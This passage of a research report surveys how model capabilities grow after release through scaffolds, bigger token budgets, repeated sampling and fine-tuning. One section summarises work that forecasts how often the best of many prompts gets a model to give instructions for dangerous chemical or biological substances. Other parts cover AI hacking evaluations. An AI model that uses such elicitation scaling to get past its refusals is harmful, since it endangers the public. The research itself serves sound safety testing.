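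Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the competition, so the solutions could not have been in their training data. Six problems make a very small test, but luck is unlikely to explain similar gains in three models. Repeated checking also uses more computation, so the gain reflects that extra computation as well as a better method.

GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25 points on the ARC-AGI-3 games by keeping its private reasoning and a summary of older moves. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and runs them this way in ChatGPT and Codex, so ARC Prize's test program had put the model in a situation its training hadn't prepared it for. An interface that treats every company's model alike can therefore suit some models much better than others.

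The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also cost less ($19,000 instead of $26,000). GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, scored 70.3% and 100% respectively.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on launch day, so the 37-point difference between them isn't a gain made after release.

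Outside companies have reported equally large differences. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source scaffold, reports that it raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%. The company has a product to promote, and as with GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison is valid only if both scores come from the same set of games.

### Comparisons that found little difference

METR often hears that its time horizon estimates must be too low because it uses general-purpose scaffolds instead of commercial coding products. In February 2026 it tested this with two such products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It had measured GPT-5 with Triframe, in which copies of the model give advice, propose actions and rate the proposals before each step.

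Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Raising Opus 4.5's token limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

METR also read some of the records and found that GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help to a user who didn't exist, and that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept to a plan after it had stopped making sense. People usually supervise these products and correct such mistakes, but METR's tests run without human input. METR adds that its adaptations of the products were still rough and that small changes to the prompts could bring moderate gains. Time horizons are also too imprecise to rule out a modest difference, but the test makes a very large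 one unlikely for these two models.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) also found small differences in success rates. It tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, with three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Eight points is just four of the 50 tasks, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 3 or 4 points. Tokens per solved task varied far more, by a factor of up to 40, which matters if a forecast specifies a small token budget.

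The best scaffold can also differ between models. *SWE-Compass* (2025) tested five models with both Claude Code and SWE-Agent, an open-source scaffold. Two did better with Claude Code and three with SWE-Agent. Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost the same with both (32.9% and 31.8%), but Qwen3-Coder scored 27.2% with SWE-Agent and 21.9% with Claude Code.

Developers don't always find the best scaffold for their own models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* used the Terminus 2 scaffold for every model on that benchmark, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

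### Which models gain the most?

Starace ran a controlled experiment on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. He tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts at each question. The scaffolds were ReAct, one that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that had the model write a complete plan before starting.

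The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where accuracy rose from 56% with ReAct to 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the difference between the best and worst scaffolds shrinks from 28 points to 14. The difference for GPT-5.5, whose runs didn't have the fault, was 6 points.

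Before the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. With the faulty runs excluded, the results on the easier questions fit this prediction. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three Claude models, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model had the largest gap.

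Part of Opus's 28 points may come from the tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor instead. In Starace's statistical model, Opus benefited almost equally from those two scaffolds, even though they organise the work differently. Their shared tools could explain this, but it could also mean that both ways of planning help. All the models ran with their reasoning mode off, so a planning scaffold may have helped more than it would have with reasoning on.

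Qian and colleagues had AI models write the scaffolds. Each builder model received 5% of the questions from four benchmarks about what people in a story know, believe and want. It used them to write a scaffold for a weaker model, which the researchers tested on 3,900 other questions. With the same five builders, average accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemini-3.5-flash.

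The stronger model had less room to improve, but its odds of success also rose less, by a factor of about 2.1 compared with 3.1 for the weaker model. On the two benchmarks that Gemini-3.5-flash already did well on, the scaffolds lowered its accuracy by about 4 and 2 points. Almost all of its improvement came from one benchmark, BigToM, where simple rules can solve many of the questions.

The scaffolds often used those rules directly, sometimes in ordinary code that replaced much of the model's reasoning. Such a gain would carry over to new questions in the same format but may not help with the same kind of problem in another form. Still, the experiment suggests how an old snapshot could keep improving. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.68 with scaffolds it had written for itself and 0.88 with scaffolds written by the stronger GPT-5.5. Each new generation of models may therefore write better scaffolds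 for older models, if people still want to use those models.

### Is the gap shrinking?

Some researchers think that elicitation after release matters less than it used to, mainly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. If the tasks involve tools and long chains of reasoning, the model already uses both well when it is released. Users then have fewer easy improvements to find, at least on similar tasks with a similar budget.

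Results on coding benchmarks mostly support this view. Post-training improved GPT-4 far more than METR's scaffolds did, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained less after its launch than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Elaborate scaffolds have also become less necessary. In July 2025 SWE-bench announced that mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold with only 100 lines of code, had reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4, beating the 62.2% that CodeStory had achieved with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In CAIS's tests, GPT-5 scored 25 points higher with Codex than with Terminus 2, but for the newer GPT-5.4 the difference was only 4 points. It was still 12 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 15 for GPT-5.4 nano.

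Other researchers think the gap remains large or is growing. Companies move on to the next model before anyone has studied the current one thoroughly, and in three years people will probably know much more about how to use today's models. A model may have hidden abilities even if nobody can yet name one. Developers also put more effort into training and scaffolds for coding than for tasks such as operating a web browser or running a small business, so the coding results may not apply to those tasks.

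As a compromise, an evaluator could estimate a model's hidden ability from its performance on the tasks that reinforcement learning covers. The evaluator would assume that, with enough work, the model could do as well on messy practical tasks as it already does on those. Even with this cautious assumption, the evaluator could still miss abilities that no one has thought to test.

People disagree partly because they mean different gaps. The evidence favours a shrinking gap on ordinary coding tasks when the launch score came from a good scaffold. But on ARC-AGI-3 and the harder GAIA questions, recent, strong models can still score much lower with an unsuitable scaffold. Reinforcement learning may make this worse, because a model can come to depend on features of the scaffold it trained with. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 fell from 37 points for GPT-6 Astra to about 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the score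 with the better scaffold had already reached the maximum and could not rise further.

### Why published cases overstate typical gains

The famous cases of scaffolds raising a model's score are a poor sample of what happens when people try to improve one. People rarely announce that a new scaffold made no difference, companies that sell scaffolds have a reason to publicise their best results, and leaderboards show only what teams choose to submit.

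The average leaderboard entry is less impressive than the records. Johnson and Helm's list has three entries that name the October snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and date from the six weeks after its launch. They average 50.0%, 1 point above Anthropic's launch score. For Claude Sonnet 4, the five later entries that name the model average 73.4%, also 1 point above the launch score. Attempts that nobody submitted probably scored lower.

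Choosing the best of several results also inflates the score through luck. Suppose three scaffolds each have a true success rate of 50%, and someone tests each on a separate set of 50 tasks. The standard error is about 7 points, so the best of the three will score about 56% on average. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports the best result from three scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This is a fair way to treat a competitor's models, and the effect of luck is much smaller because SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks. A second run of the winning scaffold would remove most of the remaining inflation.

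Forecasts based on the famous examples may also overestimate how much other models will gain. Many teams used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compete for a record on a popular benchmark, and a less popular model may not attract as much effort.

Published results can also understate gains, because companies keep some of their best scaffolds private and a null result may only mean that the researchers tried too few changes. Starace and Vats and Golev reported every combination they ran, which gives a better idea of the typical effect, but they tested only a handful of ready-made scaffolds, not what a determined team might build with months of work on one model.

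## How much does a larger computing budget per task add?

Some of the scaffolds that raised scores also used more tokens, so part of the gain came from the larger budget. When the weights and the scaffold stay the same, S(w, e, b) depends only on the budget b. A launch score is one point on the curve of success against tokens used, measured at the limit the evaluators set. They can find out how much higher the curve goes only by doing longer runs.

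### The curve and its slope

One set of long runs is enough to draw the whole curve. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen and colleagues let each run continue up to a high limit and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. If s_i is the best score in run i, κ_i is the number of tokens used by then, and there are N runs, the curve is

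y(t) = (1/N) × Σ s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ t)

Here 1(κ_i ≤ t) equals 1 if the run reached its best score within t tokens and 0 otherwise. Suppose three of ten runs succeed, after 200,000, 900,000 and 4 million tokens. The curve is then at 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens and at 30% for a budget of 5 million. It never falls, because a run keeps its best score even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

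The researchers also calculated how steeply each curve was still rising at the highest budget they tested, which they call the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts it into a gain per tenfold increase. If a score rises from 60% to 63% over the last doubling, g is 3/0.301, or about 10 points. At that rate, ten times the cap would bring the score to 73%. But a score can't exceed 100%, so every curve has to flatten eventually, and we can't tell from g when that will happen.

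McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having levelled off when g is below 1 point. Very few successes in the last doubling are enough to push g above that threshold. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two such successes give a g of 1.3. Their FrontierMath test had only 12 tasks, so a single such success in 60 runs gives a g of 5.5.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The main experiment tested six models, three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. Existing results from two of AISI's hacking tests brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven. In the main experiment, each model attempted every task five times without feedback and five times with feedback from a program on whether each answer was correct. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. When the context grew too long,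 the scaffold summarised the older parts. It ended a run if the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

Three of the five benchmarks are new here. FrontierMath contains very hard math problems whose answers a program can check. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many subjects, and HealthBench scores medical conversations against checklists written by doctors. The table compares each benchmark's usual budget, taken from the top of the published range, with this study's cap. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

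| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

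Scores on Terminal-Bench rose little, mainly because the budget grew by only 37%. The curve was nearly as steep as FrontierMath's. Evaluators who start from a smaller budget would see a much larger gain on software tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%.

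Results vary widely around the averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, with a spread of 10 to 11 points for each. The FrontierMath gain amounts to only 1.4 of the 12 tasks, and the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at the cap, as were all ten models on AISI's shorter hacking exercises. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, three of five models were still improving. Of the other two, Sonnet 4.5 probably couldn't get further, and the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. Results for SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam varied with the model and with whether it got feedback. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

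Newer models generally make better use of a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. Newer models also solved more tasks on all six benchmarks that allowed a comparison. They succeeded more consistently on all of these except HealthBench, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Models from different companies can differ just as much. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of designing circuit layouts, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with 34.5 million.

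Tillman (2026) suggests in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 benefited from extra tokens only up to about the largest amount they had used per task in training. Within the past year, some models have begun to benefit from well over that amount, at least in some fields. Outsiders usually don't know how much computation a developer used per task in training, so they can't predict the budget at which a model's performance will level off. An older model's results are therefore a poor guide to how much a new model will gain from a larger budget.

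### Larger budgets in hacking tests

AISI and the security company Irregular tested models released up to November 2025 on their private hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely and that it couldn't fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

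AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern in two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved the results of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. The 59% appears to be a relative increase, equivalent to about 18 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6. That model completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens, and 59% more would be 15.6, close to the 16 that AISI reported for it elsewhere.

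Tasks that take people longer also need larger token budgets. Across 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed to finish each task with the time a skilled person would take. The number of tokens grew as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a lot. A fixed token limit therefore tends to cut off the longest tasks first, even when the model could have finished them with more tokens.

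The token limit therefore has a large effect on time horizons. AISI estimated the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

These results may not carry over to other work. On METR's tasks, for example, a higher token limit barely changed Opus 4.5's time horizon. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its work and recover from mistakes, as it can in programming and hacking.

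### Many attempts at the same task

A budget can also pay for several separate attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1−p)^k. The probability of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

For a benchmark, pass@k is the average of this probability over all the tasks. Two benchmarks with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass@k. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it solves about 63% of the tasks within 100 attempts. If it always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest, its average success rate is also 1%, but it solves only 1% of the tasks within 100 attempts.

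Most benchmarks fall between these extremes. The table's two middle rows assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β.

| Success rates across tasks | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every task | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Moderately spread (α = 1, β = 99) | 1% | 50% | 91% |
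| Widely spread (α = 0.1, β = 9.9) | 1% | 22% | 37% |
| One task in 100 always solved, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

At large k, the result depends mostly on how many tasks have success rates close to zero. On any one task, the chance of still having no success shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over a benchmark often improves much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this by the small group of very hard tasks that remain unsolved after the easy ones are solved. If the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) for large k. In the widely spread case b is 0.1, so ten times as many attempts reduce the unsolved share by only about a fifth.

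### Predicting many attempts from a few

A small sample can reveal how much success rates vary between tasks. Suppose someone makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. They should expect about ten successes in total in each row of the table. If every task has a 1% success rate, those successes will be spread over nine or ten tasks, but in the last row all ten will come from a single task.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a forecast. They count the successes on each task and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. They then average 1 − (1−p)^k over the fitted distribution, which gives

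predicted pass@k = 1 − B(α, β+k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard function in statistics. They also save attempts by concentrating on the tasks with the fewest successes so far, since further attempts at easy tasks say little about large k.

The method was tested on records of 10,000 attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 problems in mathematics, programming and resistance to misuse. Its predictions from small parts of the data were closer to the full records than those of the older methods. The most common older method fits a straight line to the results for small k on logarithmic axes, and it sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Its points all reuse the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and the trend at small k may reflect tasks that no longer matter at large k.

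For tasks that the model never solved, the estimated success rate is still a guess that depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. No successes in 100 attempts could mean a rate of one in a thousand, one in a million or zero. The method also assumes that p stays fixed from one attempt to the next, so it doesn't account for models learning from error messages or users improving their prompts after a failure, which are two of the main ways people get more out of a model after release.

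### Forecasting rare behaviour at deployment scale

A related problem arises when many people send a model different prompts. A developer may test a few hundred prompts before release, while users send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the most effective prompt in a large set from a much smaller sample. They mainly studied prompts asking for instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances.

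A model that refuses a prompt once may still comply on another try, so the researchers estimated the probability that the model would produce the unwanted output for each prompt. In most of their tests, they used the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which they could calculate directly from the model without generating thousands of answers.

They then modeled how the highest of these probabilities, p, grows with the number of prompts, n, by assuming that −log p shrinks as a power of n. Suppose the best of 10 prompts works once in 100 million tries and the best of 100 works once in 10,000. On a base-10 scale, −log p has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 1,000 will work 1% of the time, the best of 10,000 will work 10% of the time, and the best of 100,000 will work about 32% of the time. They fitted this relationship to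 the ten highest probabilities in their sample.

When the forecasting method used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across the main tests of the most effective prompt, the method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole sample. In a smaller, more realistic test, which involved generating many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking each for a keyword, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

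Forecasters might use the same approach to estimate how well the best of many users' prompts would work on a difficult task. However, Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Users copy and improve successful prompts, so the best prompt after a year could be much better than this method predicts. The sets in the study were also at most about a thousand times the size of the sample, far smaller than the number of prompts a popular model receives.

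### One long attempt or several short ones

Whether to spend a budget on one long run or several short ones depends on the task and the model. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run given the full token cap with ten runs given a tenth of it each, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but added only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs.

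Long runs have an advantage when the model can learn from feedback. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 80% of the tasks, while a loop in which the model revised its work after feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop solved 93%, while independent attempts stayed at about 78%.

That advantage can run out. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster. These problems have no perfect answer, so they compared the best solution at each budget using Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. Independent attempts provide an exact baseline. If one group has n attempts and another has m, the best attempt overall is in the first group with probability n/(n+m), so the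 odds are n to m. Odds of ten to one correspond to 400 Elo points, so independent attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in the budget.

Some agents at first improved faster than fresh attempts would have, but by the largest budgets all four were improving more slowly than that in the combined results. On one packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single session by 264 points, which means winning about 82% of comparisons. They beat ten shorter sessions by 355 points. A launch test that uses its whole budget in one session can therefore miss gains that require no new method or extra tokens.

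### Are large budgets and answer checkers realistic?

Some of these gains may never reach a user. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, but a user with ten different answers still has to choose one. The best selection method in CodeMonkeys, for example, captured only about half of the possible improvement over a random pick. Even the runs without feedback in the study by McFadyen and colleagues have this problem, because the curve counts the best answer the model submitted. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench and no drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

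The objection is strongest for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, which gained the most from splitting the budget. People asking a medical or specialist question usually have no answer key. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain beyond the usual budget was 15.5 points with feedback on whether the model was right and 8.3 points without it. On FrontierMath, feedback made almost no difference (11.9 against 11.4 points). The objection is much weaker when the work provides a check. A programmer can run tests, a proof checker can verify a formal proof, and an attacker can see whether a break-in worked.

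Large budgets are often less expensive than they sound. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid an average of about $10 per run and at most $60. At $10 per run, five runs on each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500. Costs can still become a problem for evaluators with little time, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

Irregular suggests judging a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a $10 run works one time in twenty, each success costs $200. That may be cheap for finding a serious security flaw but far too expensive for fixing a typo. As the budget per run rises, the cost per success usually falls at first because more runs have time to finish, then rises because runs that would fail anyway use more tokens. A forecast for ordinary customers could use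 a budget near the one that minimizes the cost per success, while a forecast of what a wealthy attacker might achieve should use a higher one.

### Falling prices

A computing budget that is too expensive at launch may become affordable later. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Prices fall faster, by 66% per quarter, for scores that have only just become possible, according to 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese article on the same research. Rates also differ between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another.

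*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates, using whichever model that required, so these estimates don't follow a single model snapshot. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 per question, which *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes as a roughly 725-fold decline. The drop came from switching models, so it doesn't show how much cheaper o3 itself became.

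A price cut directly raises a given snapshot's eventual capability only if the forecast states its budget in money. If the developer halves the price per token, the same sum buys twice as many tokens. If the score rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, this would add about 3 points. When the weights are published, users can also save money by running the model on cheaper or more efficient hardware. But if a newer model reaches the same score for a small fraction of the cost, few people will pay for very long runs with the old one, even if more tokens would still raise its score.

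## How much does fine-tuning add after release?

Unlike better scaffolds and larger budgets, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can add abilities that perhaps no prompt could elicit. The gain depends heavily on how much similar training the developer did before release. In early 2025, fine-tuning on 400 examples raised one model's score on a mathematics exam from 16.5% to 57.5%. A newer model that already reasoned at length gained far less from extra training, and some training sets made it worse.

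### What outsiders can train

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train them in any way their computing resources allow. The most common method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of hardware for a large model. LoRA needs less hardware because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. If a program can grade the answers, people can also use reinforcement learning.

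A developer that sells fine-tuning of a closed model runs the training on the customer's examples, decides which snapshots and methods to allow, and keeps the resulting weights. METR worked within these limits when it fine-tuned GPT-4 to choose between actions.

E(T), introduced earlier, covers every known training method for an open model but only the permitted ones for a closed model. Two snapshots with the same launch score can therefore have different eventual capabilities just because one is open. This difference would disappear if someone stole the closed model's weights.

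### Bringing out a skill or teaching a new one

Sometimes a model already has a skill from its original training but doesn't use it, perhaps because it fails to infer what the task requires. Fine-tuning on a few examples may then be enough to bring the skill out. If the model lacks the skill, fine-tuning has to teach it, which usually takes much more data. Forecasters need to know which case applies, because someone is likely to bring out an existing skill soon after release if doing so takes little effort. But a launch test may not distinguish the two cases, since the model can fail equally badly in both.

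Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. They start from the model's surprise at each correct answer, just before it trains on that answer. If the model gave the answer a probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. An answer with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and an answer with a probability of one sixteenth costs 4. Excess description length, or EDL, is

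EDL = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) − n × s_final

Here sᵢ is the model's surprise at the i-th training answer, and s_final is the finished model's average surprise at new examples of the same task. The sum measures how much information the model received from the training answers. Subtracting n × s_final removes the surprise that would remain after training, leaving the information the model absorbed and can use on new examples.

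Suppose two models both start at 4 bits of surprise per answer and finish at 1 bit. The first has a latent skill and drops to 1 bit after a single example, so its EDL is 3 bits however many more examples it sees. The second has to learn the skill and stays at 4 bits until it has trained on 1,000 examples, so its EDL is 3,000 bits. A chart of scores before and after training would look the same for both.

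EDL per example also changes differently for the two models as the training set grows. For the first model, it falls from 3 bits with one example to 0.3 bits with ten. For the second, it stays at zero until the model learns the skill, then jumps to 3 bits. Real learning is less abrupt, but Donoway and colleagues report the same general pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. EDL per token falls steadily when training brings out a skill the model already has, and rises at first when training teaches a new one.

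Another experiment tested whether prior knowledge causes the difference. After a model was taught a skill such as multiplication, a task that used the skill changed from one pattern to the other, and the model needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn it. In a control with randomly shuffled training answers, EDL fell almost to zero, because memorising random answers doesn't make a model better at new questions.

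*Bits That Count* applies the measure to several model families and kinds of task, and reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, out of the billions in a typical model.

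For at least one skill, fine-tuning seems to work largely through mechanisms the model already had. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) studied whether models follow a document in the prompt when it contradicts what they have memorised. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised the share of cases in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model followed the document from 59% to 96%. The trained model still relied on seven of the eight attention heads (small components that move information between words) that had mattered most for this task before training. Before training, the model also had a pattern of internal activity linked to following the document, and adding more of it without fine-tuning recovered 35% of the gain on a related test.

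EDL has limits as a forecasting tool. An evaluator has to fine-tune the model to calculate it, and the result depends on the training method. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet apply to reinforcement learning. A model that is only learning the answer format can also look as if its skill was latent, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They leave open whether the growth of EDL can predict the highest score a model will reach. For now, an evaluator can use EDL at launch to find out whether a small training set would unlock a particular skill.

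### The ceiling across thousands of models

People have published so many fine-tuned versions of open models that researchers can study the results as a population. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 5,000 existing results and tested another 2,400 models. They asked how high fine-tuned models score, given the amount of computation used to pre-train the base model.

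The ceiling here is the 0.98 conditional quantile, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of training compute don't exceed. The highest score would be a worse measure because it tends to rise as more people try, even if methods stay the same, and a single cheater can set it. One model based on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on hard mathematics problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%.

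To find the ceiling, the researchers fitted a curve with an uneven penalty. If a model scores y and the curve predicts q, the penalty is

- 0.98 × (y − q) when the model is above the curve
- 0.02 × (q − y) when it is below

A miss above the curve costs 49 times as much as an equal miss below it. This pushes the curve upward until only about 2% of the models remain above it. (The researchers used a slightly smoothed version of the penalty.) The curve itself is a sigmoid, or S-curve:

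q(z) = y₀ + A / (1 + e^−(c + dz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so it rises by 1 with each tenfold increase. The ceiling starts near y₀, climbs, and levels off at y₀ + A. The constants c and d set where the climb happens and how steep it is.

To test whether the curve could predict later models' performance, the researchers divided the models into four periods from mid-2022 to March 2025, fitted the curve on one period and checked it on the next. The table gives the ceiling for a base model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, estimated from all four periods together.

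| Benchmark | What it tests | Ceiling at 10²⁴ operations | Did the curve hold in the next period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Less well in the earliest test |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition problems | 53.9% | No, the ceiling rose |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Yes |
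| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 42.4% | Yes |

On the four benchmarks marked "yes", the share of newer models scoring at or below the predicted ceiling was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%, or between 96% and 100%. A curve that was far too high would also pass this test, because all the models would be under it. The researchers therefore also checked the average penalty, which grows with distance from the curve, and it stayed stable on the same four benchmarks.

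The curves also remained reasonably accurate for the 2,400 extra models, which date from April 2024 to March 2026. On most benchmarks, the best of these models stayed below the old ceiling. The main exceptions were in mathematics, where the ceiling rose mostly for base models with a lot of training compute.

Fine-tuning added much more on MATH and IFEval than on MMLU-Pro, which depends on knowledge. Base models already scored close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it on the other two. Fine-tuning on a modest dataset can teach a model to follow instructions or write out its working, but it can't easily teach it the facts that a larger model learned in pre-training.

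### Compute as a predictor, and its limits for one model

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training compute predicts a model's potential more reliably than the base model's score does. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, but the ceiling on scores after fine-tuning rose much more consistently with compute. A likely reason is that base models have had little practice answering questions, so their scores depend partly on how well the test's format happens to suit them, and fine-tuning removes much of this dependence.

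This evidence is weaker than a direct comparison of two forecasts. A ceiling estimated from many models is naturally smoother than a single model's score. In the study's numerical test, replacing a flat line that ignored compute with the compute curve reduced the average error in coverage only from 3.6% to 2.2%. The finding also concerns raw base models, while most launch scores come from models that the developer has already post-trained, and those scores may predict later performance much better.

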